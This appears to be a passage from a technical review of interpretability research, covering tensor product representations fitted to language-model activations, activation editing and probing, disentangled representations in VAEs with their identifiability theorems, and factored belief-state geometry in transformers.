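In the prompts about people and cities, each word had its own vector, and the model had to link one vector to another. A language model can also hold several words in a single vector. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the formula that fitted the letter networks, a sum of filler-role products followed by a linear transformation, also fits these vectors.

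### What a full stop holds

DISCOVER, the method used on the letter networks, needs a single vector that encodes a whole structure. A transformer isn't built to produce one, because each layer has a separate vector for every token. But each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can hold information about the whole sentence. Earlier studies also found that punctuation marks carry information about the whole sentence, such as whether it is true.

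McCoy and colleagues recorded the full stop's vector at five depths in seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B. The inputs were lists of three to five nouns, sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and complex sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer".

Separate decoders, each a six-layer transformer, were trained to write out the input word for word from the full stop's vector alone, to check that these vectors contain the sentences. The decoders got every subject-verb-object sentence right, at every depth in every model. They usually got more than 85% of the lists and more than 50% of the complex sentences exactly right.

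McCoy and colleagues then fitted TPRs to the vectors at the full stops and gave the resulting vectors to the same decoders. For lists, TPRs whose roles count from both ends did about as well as the real vectors. TPRs whose roles name the preceding word did much worse, although they had 301 roles and the first kind had only 12. For subject-verb-object sentences, a TPR with three roles scored 100%.

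We can't learn much about grammar from that perfect score, because the subject is always the second word and the object always the fifth. The score also doesn't show reuse. The sentences contain 80 nouns and 16 verbs, and each word's vector in the fit had 100 entries, so all 96 vectors could be linearly independent. As with the door codes, the fit could then give every word in every role an unrelated vector.

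The complex sentences do separate grammar from word order. For these, McCoy and colleagues compared word positions counted from both ends of the sentence with syntactic roles, which give a word's path through the sentence's grammatical tree. Positions did much better. This could have been because the decoders had to reproduce the words in order, but positions still did better when the researchers trained new decoders to write out the grammatical tree instead. The representation at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order, from which a decoder can work out the grammar.

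### Why the approximation decodes better than the original

On complex sentences, the decoders did better with the TPR formula's vectors than with the real ones they were trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder scored 0.96 on the TPR vectors and 0.71 on the real ones.

McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors follow the TPR's structure only approximately. The decoder learns to rely on this structure, so deviations from it sometimes cause errors. The fitted formula produces vectors without these deviations, which makes them easier to decode.

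A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the formula receives the correct words and roles as input. If the model has recorded "sailor" in some sentence at only a third of its usual strength, the decoder may miss the word in the real vector, but the formula always adds it at full strength. The score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the real vector contained enough information to recover 96% of the sentences. It does show that the decoder relies on the part of the vector that the TPR describes, since the decoder was never trained on the formula's vectors.

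The rest of the vector may encode specific combinations of words. Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to the vectors at the full stops of sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 nouns and five verbs. At the last layer, the fits explained 64% of the variance in OLMo 2 13B, 71% in Qwen3 8B and 74% in GPT-OSS 20B. Only three words vary in these sentences, and each fit could sum a separate vector for each word in its role. Apart from errors in the fit, the remaining 26% to 36% must therefore depend on combinations of words, such as a particular subject with a particular verb.

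The TPR fit three embedding models more closely, explaining at least 90% of the variance. These models are trained to turn a whole sentence into one vector for uses such as search.

### Replacing everything GPT-OSS reads

The decoders for the full stops were separate networks, so their success doesn't show that the language models themselves use the code. McCoy and colleagues therefore turned to GPT-OSS's own answers on six tasks:

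- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, where the model picks the first conclusion on a list that follows from two premises
- short Python programs, whose output the model has to predict
- putting a sentence into the passive
- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a yes/no question.

They did not change the instructions and worked examples, since these are the same in every prompt. From the point where the prompts differ, they replaced every input token's vector with a TPR at all 25 layers. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the replacements.

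They compared five role schemes. The table shows what each one assumes about the vector for "helped" in "The spy helped the poet":

| Role scheme | Contents of the vector for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | "the", "spy" and "helped", in no order |
| Place, own token only | "helped" as the third word |
| Place, all tokens so far | "the", "spy" and "helped", each with its place |
| Task role, own token only | "helped" as the verb |
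| Task role, all tokens so far | "the", "spy" and "helped", each with its grammatical role and a label for the verb's vector |

In the last scheme, the role of "spy" depends on which word's vector it is in, so a word can affect different vectors in different ways. For example, in "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" probably affects the vector for "poet" differently from the vector for "spy", because it describes the poet.

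The last scheme did best on all six tasks. With it, GPT-OSS's accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points lower than with the model's own vectors, and the largest gap was in arithmetic. This suggests that a token's vector contains traces of earlier tokens, and that their roles depend on the task. In the three language tasks, though, the scheme with places for all tokens so far was almost as good.

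The best scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks, which could have given it an advantage. But the number of roles can't fully explain its success, because for syllogisms it had 1,772 task roles, fewer than the 1,956 places.

The replacement tests how GPT-OSS represents a problem, not how it solves it. For 7 + −6 × 3, the formula adds up terms for the separate numbers and symbols but has no term for the product of −6 and 3. GPT-OSS still gets nearly all the sums right, so it must be able to work out the product afterwards from the terms for the separate numbers.

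### Moving a single word

McCoy and colleagues also edited single words and phrases, as they had edited single letters in the small networks.

Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and suppose the goal is to make GPT-OSS treat "polite" as describing the economists. According to the best role scheme, the full stop's vector contains "polite" as an adjective of the object. The edit removes this term and adds "polite" as an adjective of the subject:

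new vector = old vector − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

Both roles here also include the label for the full stop's vector. The same kind of edit applies at every layer and to every other token whose contents should change. The prompt text stays the same, but if the task is to put the sentence into the present tense, the answer should now be "The polite economists stop the tourists".

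Edits that moved an adjective in this way worked 98% of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time, and moving a relative clause worked 96% of the time, although these edits change many words at once. Moving the clause also requires a verb to change from singular to plural. GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to its input, so the edits can't work by changing a built-in position code.

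Other edits replaced one word or number with another. Changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits succeeded 97.8% of the time. In the Python programs, edits that changed which function a program called succeeded 95% of the time, and edits that changed which list it used succeeded 96% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, the average success rate was 90.3%.

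McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the word's own vector, leaving its traces in later tokens unchanged. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", for example, they would edit the vector for "spy" but not those for "helped", "poet" or the full stop. This worked almost as well as the full edit. But the success rate dropped substantially when they edited only a word's own vector to move it to a new role. GPT-OSS seems to get a word's identity mostly from the word's own token, while information about the arrangement is spread over many tokens.

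The edits might still have changed only a word's place in the sentence, and not its grammatical role. To test this, the researchers used pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places but between different roles:

| Before | After | Change of role |
|---|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian. | From the phrase about the subject to the object |
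| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian. | From the object to the phrase about the object |

In both rows, "popular" goes from fifth place to eighth. If only places mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. McCoy and colleagues made 16 such swaps, using several sentence types and two tasks. In 12 of them, the wrong edit (the one for the other sentence) worked at most 7% of the time, while the right edits always worked at least 94% of the time. In the other four, all with relative clauses, the wrong edit worked between 38% and 61% of the time. The edits therefore depend mainly on grammatical role, but place seems to matter too when the sentence has a relative clause. The full stops, in contrast, recorded mostly word order.

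### Words in roles the fit has not seen

As with the letter networks, these edits would also work on a table of unrelated vectors, so McCoy and colleagues again left some pairs out of the fit and tested whether it could predict them.

The experiments on full stops used lists of five nouns and withheld certain pairs of noun and position. In the three models used to tune the fit, accuracy on lists with all five pairs withheld was between 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 1 in 120 for guessing the order of the five nouns. Without the penalty from the letter experiments, which encourages the fit to leave dimensions unused, accuracy was zero. The other models and layers also did much better than chance, except for the first layer in some cases.

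The table gives the results for GPT-OSS with two withheld pairs, where chance is 0.50. The researchers used these pairs to choose the penalty strength, but separate test pairs showed the same pattern.

| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Syllogisms | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Python programs | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Passive | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Present tense | 1.00 | 1.00 |
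| Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The failure on arithmetic is worse than it looks, because the order of two numbers doesn't matter when the model multiplies them, so guessing should succeed more than half the time. GPT-OSS may represent a number differently when multiplying it than when adding it. But the fit also had little data, because there are only ten digits and the researchers withheld three of them from each place, whereas the language tasks have many nouns.

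The perfect scores on the language tasks are less impressive than the results for full stops. GPT-OSS looks up the same input vector for "doctor" wherever the word appears, and much of that vector may remain in later layers, so some reuse across roles is built in. A full stop's input vector is the same after every sentence, so any information about the nouns at that position must have come from other tokens. The architecture may still contribute to reuse there, since an attention head applies the same matrices to a word wherever it occurs.

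### Analogies, probes and patching from one formula

If a model's vectors are TPRs, several standard interpretability methods should work on them, and it should be possible to predict their results from the fitted formula. Zhang and McCoy derived three of these methods and compared each derived version with the usual one. (They also built sparse autoencoders from the same fits.)

The first is the additive analogy. Let v(2 1 7) be a small network's vector for the list 2 1 7. Then

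v(2 1 7) − v(3 1 0) + v(3 5 0) ≈ v(2 5 7)

The last two vectors on the left represent sequences that differ only in the second place, so if they are TPRs, subtracting one from the other leaves only the vector for "5 in second place" minus the vector for "1 in second place". Adding this difference to v(2 1 7) changes the 1 to a 5. In the same way, subtracting the vector for "the doctor will help the student" from the vector for "the lawyer will help the student", then adding the result to the vector for "the doctor will see the patient", should give the vector for "the lawyer will see the patient".

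Zhang and McCoy calculated these differences from the fitted fillers, roles and W, without using the network's vectors for the second and third items. The results matched or beat ordinary analogies. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, differences from sentence pairs with the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to each other and a similarity of 0.94 to the difference predicted by the formula.

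The second method is the linear probe. To find the filler in role j from an activation vector h, the formula gives the scores

scores = F(uⱼᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺(h − b)

The probe applies the operations in the formula from right to left. It first subtracts the constant b and applies W⁺, an approximate inverse of W, to recover the table of filler-role products. It then multiplies the table by uⱼ, the unbinding vector for role j, to estimate the filler. The identity matrix I only makes this multiplication work on the flattened table. Finally, the probe uses F to compare the estimate with every known filler and picks the one with the highest score.

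A subject probe and an object probe differ only in uⱼ. For EmbeddingGemma, probes constructed this way were at least 99.8% accurate, like probes trained in the usual way. For ModernBERT, the trained probe identified 99.3% of subjects and the constructed probe identified 89.6%.

The third method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. The prompts were of the form "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the model had to supply "linguist". In a second prompt the subject was "actor". Zhang and McCoy ran the model on one prompt and used the formula to calculate how the activation would change if the subject were different. They then compared the effects of the real and calculated patches at every layer and token. The correlations were 0.9998 for OLMo 2 13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3 8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS 20B.

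Correlations this high are easier to reach when most patches have little effect. That is expected here, because the information about the subject is at the subject's token in early layers and at the last token in late layers. But the real and calculated effects differed by only about 0.001 on average, so they also agree in size.

These derivations explain why methods that researchers developed separately all work on the same vectors. They are weak evidence for reusable fillers, because all three methods would also work if the vectors were sums of unrelated vectors for "lawyer as subject", "lawyer as object" and so on. In the analogy, for instance, "lawyer" is the subject of both sentences that contain it. A further test on the embedding models provides better evidence. Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role. The fits explained 95%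 of the variance in sentences with a withheld noun-role pair, compared with 97% in ordinary test sentences.

### A probe with its own binding operation

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, read pairs of concepts out of language models with a different binding operation. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1, and bound two concepts by multiplying their vectors entry by entry. With only four entries, for example:

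| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Mexico | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| peso | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Mexico bound to peso | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

Multiplying the bound vector by Mexico again gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is peso. Every vector is its own inverse, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1.

The language model reads an incomplete analogy, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". A second network converts the model's activations into the vector for "Denmark bound to krone, plus Mexico bound to peso". Multiplying this vector by the one for Mexico should give the vector for peso plus some noise. In tests on six models with 355 million to 109 billion parameters, this method's first choice was the right word in 83% of cases on average. In 76% of cases it recovered exactly the last pair, such as Mexico and peso.

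These results are weak evidence of how the models themselves bind concepts. The second network has at least 55 million parameters and learns to produce the bound vectors from examples, so the binding could come entirely from its training. It could even have learned that Mexico goes with peso, because the test analogies used the same pairs as the training analogies, in a different wording. Bronzini and colleagues checked that the method fails on shuffled activations, so it needs information from the model, but that information might be only "Mexico" and the topic of currencies.

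For the two models that Bronzini and colleagues examined by topic, the probe found no concepts in about 90% of the mathematical analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to". They suggest that such analogies are rare in the models' training text, but the second network may have failed to learn them. The main version of the method converts activations in one direction only, so it can't test whether a model uses the pairs. Bronzini and colleagues also tried a two-way version that steers the model's text.

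### Supplied roles and template sentences

The TPR fits have a related weakness, because McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves. In the arithmetic task, they drew on their own knowledge of arithmetic, and a number's role includes its place, whether it is negative and which operators have come before it. A fit can succeed with more distinctions than the model makes, so the successful scheme is only an upper limit on the distinctions that GPT-OSS makes. They also used the same roles at all 25 layers, although different layers probably encode different things. In 2020, some of the same researchers used a version of the method that learns its own roles, but on a much smaller recurrent network.

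The inputs are also far simpler than ordinary text. The sentences come from small grammars, their words are single tokens in GPT-OSS's vocabulary, and the arithmetic uses only numbers from −9 to 9. In ordinary text, the fillers and roles would be much harder to specify in advance. Only one model did the six tasks, and even that took over 3,000 GPU hours.

McCoy and colleagues also don't explain how the model builds these vectors or what later layers do with them. They don't claim that GPT-OSS computes tensor products, and the usual components of a transformer don't include that operation.

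### Do networks implement symbols?

Even with these limits, the results bear on the old dispute about whether neural networks need symbols. There are three main positions:

- **Eliminative:** theories of the mind can do without symbols. A symbolic description of a network is at best a rough summary and often misleading.
- **Implementational:** a network can only behave like a symbol system by being one inside. This was Fodor and Pylyshyn's view.
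- **Approximate:** networks come close to symbol systems without matching them exactly. Smolensky, a co-author of the 2026 study, proposed this in 1988 under the name limitivism.

McCoy and colleagues argue for the approximate position. The eliminative view has trouble explaining why GPT-OSS still answers correctly when a symbolic formula replaces everything it has read, or why editing one symbol changes the answer as predicted. At least for these tasks, this is a strong argument against the idea that symbolic descriptions are just loose summaries. But a short program could solve each task perfectly, so a symbolic description should work best on tasks like these. An eliminativist could accept the results and still doubt that they extend to ordinary conversation.

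Against the implementational view, McCoy and colleagues point out that the edits worked only 90% of the time and that the formula's vectors were easier to decode than the real ones. The first point isn't convincing, since the edits use estimated vectors and hand-picked roles and so would sometimes fail even on a perfect symbol system. The variance left unexplained by Zhang and McCoy's fits is better evidence, because it suggests that a sentence's vector depends partly on the combination of words. A defender of the view could reply that the model may not use that part.

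Behaviour on new combinations is also hard to reconcile with an exact symbol system. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject in training often made mistakes when it was an object. A symbol system that can represent "hedgehog" and "object" should be able to combine them. The withheld-pair tests don't contradict this, since GPT-OSS's own training data presumably included the withheld words in those roles.

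Whichever view is right, the networks weren't built with these roles, so they must have learned them. This counts against the idea that symbols have to be innate, though language models learn from far more words than any child hears, and those words come from people who may already think in symbols.

The approximate and implementational positions differ most over the part of the vectors that the formula leaves out. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this part may help with aspects of language that don't follow strict rules. In the six tasks, GPT-OSS lost at most 2.36 points without it. A larger loss when the formula replaces the model's vectors for ordinary text would suggest that the model does use this part, but testing that requires a role scheme for such text, which nobody has yet.

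## Independent hidden factors in generative models and transformers

The tests on GPT-OSS relied on roles that researchers had written down in advance. Research on disentangled representations tries to find the positions from the data instead. It mostly uses pictures. The positions are factors of variation, which are the separate ways the pictures differ, such as shape, size and orientation. The concepts are the values of each factor, such as "heart" or "square" for shape. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate or group of coordinates, so changing only an object's size changes only the coordinates for size.

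### Pictures made from known factors

Researchers need to know the true factors to check whether a method has found them, so they generate the pictures with a program. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, drew every combination of three shapes (a heart, an oval and a square), six sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 horizontal and 32 vertical locations. The resulting set of 737,280 black-and-white pictures is now called dSprites. Other sets show cars or coloured solids.

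Their method is a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two networks. The encoder turns a picture x into a short vector z, and the decoder turns z back into a picture. The encoder doesn't give exact values. For each coordinate of z it gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − β · D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

- **q(z|x)** is the encoder's distribution over z for the picture x.
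- **E[log p(x|z)]** is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original picture, averaged over draws from q. It is high when the reconstruction is good.
- **p(z)** is the prior, a fixed distribution in which the coordinates are independent and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
- **D** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. For each coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).
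- **β** sets how heavily this distance counts. An ordinary VAE has β = 1.

A coordinate that doesn't depend on the picture has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and its penalty is 0. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of ½(4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) ≈ 3.8. If β is 4, using that coordinate lowers the total loss only if it raises the log-probability of the picture by more than 15.2. Higgins and colleagues expected this penalty to produce an efficient code with independent coordinates, and hoped that these coordinates would match the true factors.

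On dSprites, this largely worked. With β = 4, horizontal location, vertical location and size each had their own coordinate. Two more coordinates encoded orientation, roughly as the cosine and sine of an angle, like the circles for digits. Over a full turn, they went through one cycle for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square, which looks the same after a quarter turn. Higgins and colleagues don't describe a coordinate for shape. On their disentanglement score, the β-VAE reached 99% and an ordinary VAE 62%.

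Raising β also made reconstructions blurrier, and if β was too high, the factors became mixed again. Choosing β requires having some labels or inspecting how each coordinate changes the picture. Higgins and colleagues also warned that coordinates can be independent without matching the true factors.

### Why pictures alone can't fix the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this warning into a theorem. The simplest case has two factors, say size s and brightness b, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new coordinates by rotating the axes:

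u = 0.8s + 0.6b

v = −0.6s + 0.8b

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so they are independent because they are jointly normal. They therefore have the same joint distribution as s and b.

Now take a decoder that draws the right picture from s and b. A second decoder can take u and v, compute s = 0.8u − 0.6v and b = 0.6u + 0.8v, and then do the same as the first. The two models produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, but they disagree about what the factors are:

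| Picture | First model (s, b) | Second model (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Large, average brightness | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Large, bright | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) |

The two pictures differ only in brightness, yet both of the second model's coordinates change. No amount of data can show which model is right, because both fit every picture equally well. There are infinitely many such models, one for each angle of rotation.

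It might seem that the trouble comes from the normal distribution, which is perfectly round. A rotated square, for example, has its corners in different places, so rotation would change the distribution of two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1. Locatello and colleagues get around this by changing the shape of the distribution before the rotation and changing it back afterwards. Their construction works for any two or more independent factors with a continuous density:

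1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a normal distribution.
3. Rotate the axes so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

The first step leaves two uniform factors with values 0.84 and 0.50 unchanged. The second gives about (1, 0), the rotation above gives (0.8, −0.6), and the last step gives about (0.79, 0.27). The new coordinates are still independent and uniform, but each depends on both original factors.

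The theorem is about continuous factors, but discrete ones have a similar problem. Suppose a and b are the first two digits of a random door code. The last digits of a + b and a + 2b are also random and independent, and together they determine a and b. So you can't tell from a list of door codes, however long, whether the "positions" are the two digits or the two sums, unless something marks the digits as separate.

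Disentanglement can still work, but only if a method favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, and this preference, called an inductive bias, suits the data. The β-VAE has at least one such bias, since its encoder gives each coordinate its own spread but can't represent correlations between coordinates. Rotating the axes can introduce such correlations, so the choice of axes can affect the training objective even though rotation leaves the prior unchanged.

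### Methods, settings and luck

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well such preferences work in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE, including the β-VAE, on seven sets of pictures. For each kind of VAE and set of pictures, they tried six strengths of the VAE's extra term, with 50 random seeds at each strength. The random seed determines the initial weights and other chance events in training. In total, they trained 6 × 7 × 6 × 50 = 12,600 models.

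The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the seed. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

This is a bigger problem because researchers need labels to compute the disentanglement scores that identify good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried to identify them without labels, using the reconstruction error and other quantities available from training, but none of these predicted the scores reliably. They also chose a setting on one set of pictures and used it on another. Judged by the same score, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59% of the time, compared with 81% when only the seed changed.

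The methods did make the coordinates of the random draws z uncorrelated, which was the direct aim of most of them. But researchers usually use the encoder's means as the representation, and in all but one method the correlations between those means generally grew as the extra term got stronger.

The comparison covers one network design and six strengths per method, fixed beforehand, so some methods might have done better with more tuning. The six methods are also closely related. The results are good evidence against trusting a single impressive run of a VAE, but weaker evidence about methods with very different assumptions.

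### What makes the factors recoverable

A model is identifiable if any two versions of it that fit the data perfectly must have the same hidden factors. Researchers accept differences in the order of the factors and in the scale of each, since a coordinate that grows with the logarithm of size still represents size. Even this weaker form of identifiability requires an added assumption that holds for the true axes but not for rotated ones.

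**Auxiliary labels.** *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each picture comes with another observation, such as a class label or the time. The factors must be independent within each class, and their distributions must vary enough between classes. Different factor values must also produce different pictures before noise is added.

Suppose the label is day or night. Size and brightness both have variance 1 by day, but at night the variance of brightness rises to 4. The rotated coordinates u and v are uncorrelated by day, but at night their covariance is −0.48 × 1 + 0.48 × 4 = 1.44, so they violate the assumption, while size and brightness satisfy it. If only the average brightness changed at night, u and v would stay uncorrelated and the label wouldn't help. In general, Khemakhem and colleagues recover functions of the factors,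 but these may be linearly mixed together. Once they exclude, roughly speaking, the cases where only averages change, they recover each factor separately, though the factors may be in a different order and each may be transformed by its own function.

The label doesn't have to name any factor. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, show that it can be the time index or the history of a time series. (ICA, or independent component analysis, is the older field that studies how to recover independent sources from mixtures of them.)

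In two successive frames of a video, most factors usually stay the same. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that the two pictures in each pair differ in a fixed number of factors. They assume that this number is known, but not which factors differ. The shared factors must vary enough across pairs that, for each factor, there are two pairs that both keep it fixed and share no other fixed factor. The factors must be continuous and independent, and the map from factors to pictures must be smooth and reversible. Under these conditions, every model that fits the pairs recovers all the factors, though possibly in a different order and with each factor transformed by its own function.

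The two pictures in the table show why. They differ only in brightness, so a model that has to keep one coordinate fixed can use size and brightness as its coordinates, but not u and v. In practice, the method also estimates how many factors changed. For each pair, it finds the coordinates that differ least and averages them.

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) had studied pairs with more information, such as pairs known to agree on a particular factor, or pairs where one example is known to rank higher on a factor. They also examined the case where only some factors have labels.

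**Restrictions on the decoder.** Some researchers rule out the second decoder directly. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) assumes a picture is the sum of several parts, each controlled by its own group of factors, and identifies these groups under further conditions. This assumption suits scenes with separate objects, but not the size and brightness of one object, because the effect of brightness depends on how many pixels the object covers.

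*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) constrains the decoder's Jacobian, the table of how much each pixel changes with a small change in each factor. It requires the changes due to different factors to be perpendicular as vectors of pixels. Its guarantees of recovering the generative model, up to the usual ambiguities, cover both dependent and independent factors. But perpendicularity alone doesn't always identify the factors. If two normally distributed factors have linear, perpendicular effects of equal size on the pixels, then u and v do too, so a guarantee of unique axes has to exclude this case.

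Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, generalize the idea by defining factors in terms of how they act on the data instead of their probabilities. They give several such criteria and prove that each identifies the factors' subspaces, even when the factors are correlated and the map from factors to data can't be inverted. This is weaker than finding every axis, because a subspace can have several coordinates, but it needs no assumptions about how the factors are distributed.

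**Sparsity.** If size affects only some pixels and brightness only others, then u and v each affect both sets. A method that minimizes the number of connections between factors and pixels will therefore favor the true axes. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that this works if each factor is the only one that influences every variable in some group of observed variables, such as pixels. The factors can then be identified without labels, up to their order and a separate function applied to each. This result required as many observed variables as factors, but *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extended it to data with more variables than factors, as is usual for pictures.

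When the condition fails for some factors, partial recovery may still be possible. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares two groups of observed variables and separates the factors that influence both groups from those that influence only one. It doesn't necessarily separate the factors within each of these sets from one another.

Klindt and colleagues assume a different kind of sparsity in their argument for sparse autoencoders, namely that few factors are active at a time. They argue that a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the factors up to a linear map if every factor matters for the task and the activations preserve them all. Sparse coding can then undo the linear map, leaving only the order of the factors unknown.

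These results apply to a perfect fit, usually to unlimited data. They don't guarantee that training will find such a fit or that real pictures meet the assumptions, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge for their theorem about pairs.

### One joint space or a space for each factor

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, not to have independent coordinates, but predicting well can require it to track hidden factors. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from small random processes whose hidden states the transformers never saw. An ideal predictor would keep a belief state, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given the tokens so far. The researchers could read this belief state linearly from the residual stream, the activations that a transformer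 passes from layer to layer.

If several independent processes run side by side, the network could represent its beliefs about their states in two ways. Suppose there are two processes, each with states X and Y, and the tokens so far make it 80% likely that the first is in X and 30% likely that the second is. A joint representation has a number for each combination: 0.24 for XX, 0.56 for XY, 0.06 for YX and 0.14 for YY. These must add up to 1, so only three of them can vary freely. A factored representation needs only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of each combination can be calculated from these, for example 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56 for XY.

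The factored code loses information if the processes are correlated. When XX and YY each have probability 0.5, each process has a 50% chance of being in X. The same is true when all four combinations have probability 0.25, so the factored code can't distinguish the two cases.

For N processes with d states each, the joint representation varies in dᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored one in N(d − 1). With three states, the numbers are:

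| Processes | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

The joint representation is the tensor product of the belief vectors for each factor. Unlike a TPR, it multiplies all of these vectors together, so it resembles a code for whole combinations.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which geometry a transformer learns when there are five factors. Three are copies of the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states. At each step, each copy stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits 0, 1 or 2, and this symbol matches the new state 60% of the time. The other two factors are copies of the Bloch Walk process, which emits one of four symbols at each step. Bloch Walk cannot be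 described with finitely many ordinary hidden states, but a belief about it still varies in two dimensions.

At each step, the five symbols determine one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. For example, the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3, 1 make token 200, and 0, 1, 1, 3, 1 make token 201. As with 347 and 342 in Llama 3, nothing in the input shows that the two tokens share their last three symbols, or that there are five factors.

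The main network had four layers and 120-dimensional activations. Shai and colleagues made several measurements at its last layer:

- **Content.** Linear regression recovered the belief states of all five factors accurately.
- **Number of dimensions.** Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. After training, it took 11. The prediction for this measure was 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one.
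- **Separation.** They varied one factor's symbols while holding the others fixed, and found the directions in which the activations moved. The dimensions for the five factors added up to 14, while the factors together took up 12. The overlap between the two main directions of each factor and those of the others also fell sharply during training.

The totals of 14 and 12 suggest that the factors share few directions, but subspaces that share no directions need not be perpendicular. The overlap measurements are better evidence that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

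The network factors even when it has room for all 242 joint dimensions. Results were similar with activation vectors of 480 entries and of 120, which is too few to hold them all. Factoring begins before the first layer. The learned token vectors span about 12 dimensions, as expected if each symbol had its own vector. A factor with three symbols needs two dimensions and a factor with four needs three, so three factors of the first kind and two of the second need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

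The results for recurrent networks and LSTMs were less clear. A recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, but one with 64 units needed about 16. Both types were still closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

These results are strong evidence against a code for whole combinations. They don't show whether the network reuses concepts across positions, because the factors could lie in separate subspaces even if each state of each factor had its own unrelated vector. The three identical Mess3 factors could be used to test this, by fitting a single map from one factor's states to another's and checking whether it also works on states left out of the fit. Shai and colleagues also didn't edit a factor's subspace to see whether only that factor's predictions changed.

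### When the factors are not independent

A factored representation can remain accurate even when the factors influence each other. In a second experiment, the factors formed a chain, and each factor's symbol determined which version of the rules the next factor followed. The network still used about 10 dimensions. This is possible because each token reveals all five symbols, so the belief about each factor can be updated separately.

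In a third experiment, Shai and colleagues removed this advantage by replacing a share ε of the tokens with random ones. If one of the five symbols in a token is very unlikely given the earlier tokens, the whole token is probably noise, so the other four symbols are poor evidence too. The beliefs about the factors therefore become correlated, and only a joint representation allows the best predictions.

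Even so, the networks' representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. They stayed close to the factored form when ε was 0.05 or less, but at 0.1 or more they slowly gained dimensions as training continued and the networks' predictions improved. Even with half the tokens replaced, the final distribution of variance across dimensions was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

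Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, and keep factoring for a while even when this makes them less accurate. The early drop in dimensions supports this, but the separate factors may be the easiest part of the task, and the correlations a smaller refinement that takes longer to learn. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because a tendency to learn simple structure first is itself an inductive bias.

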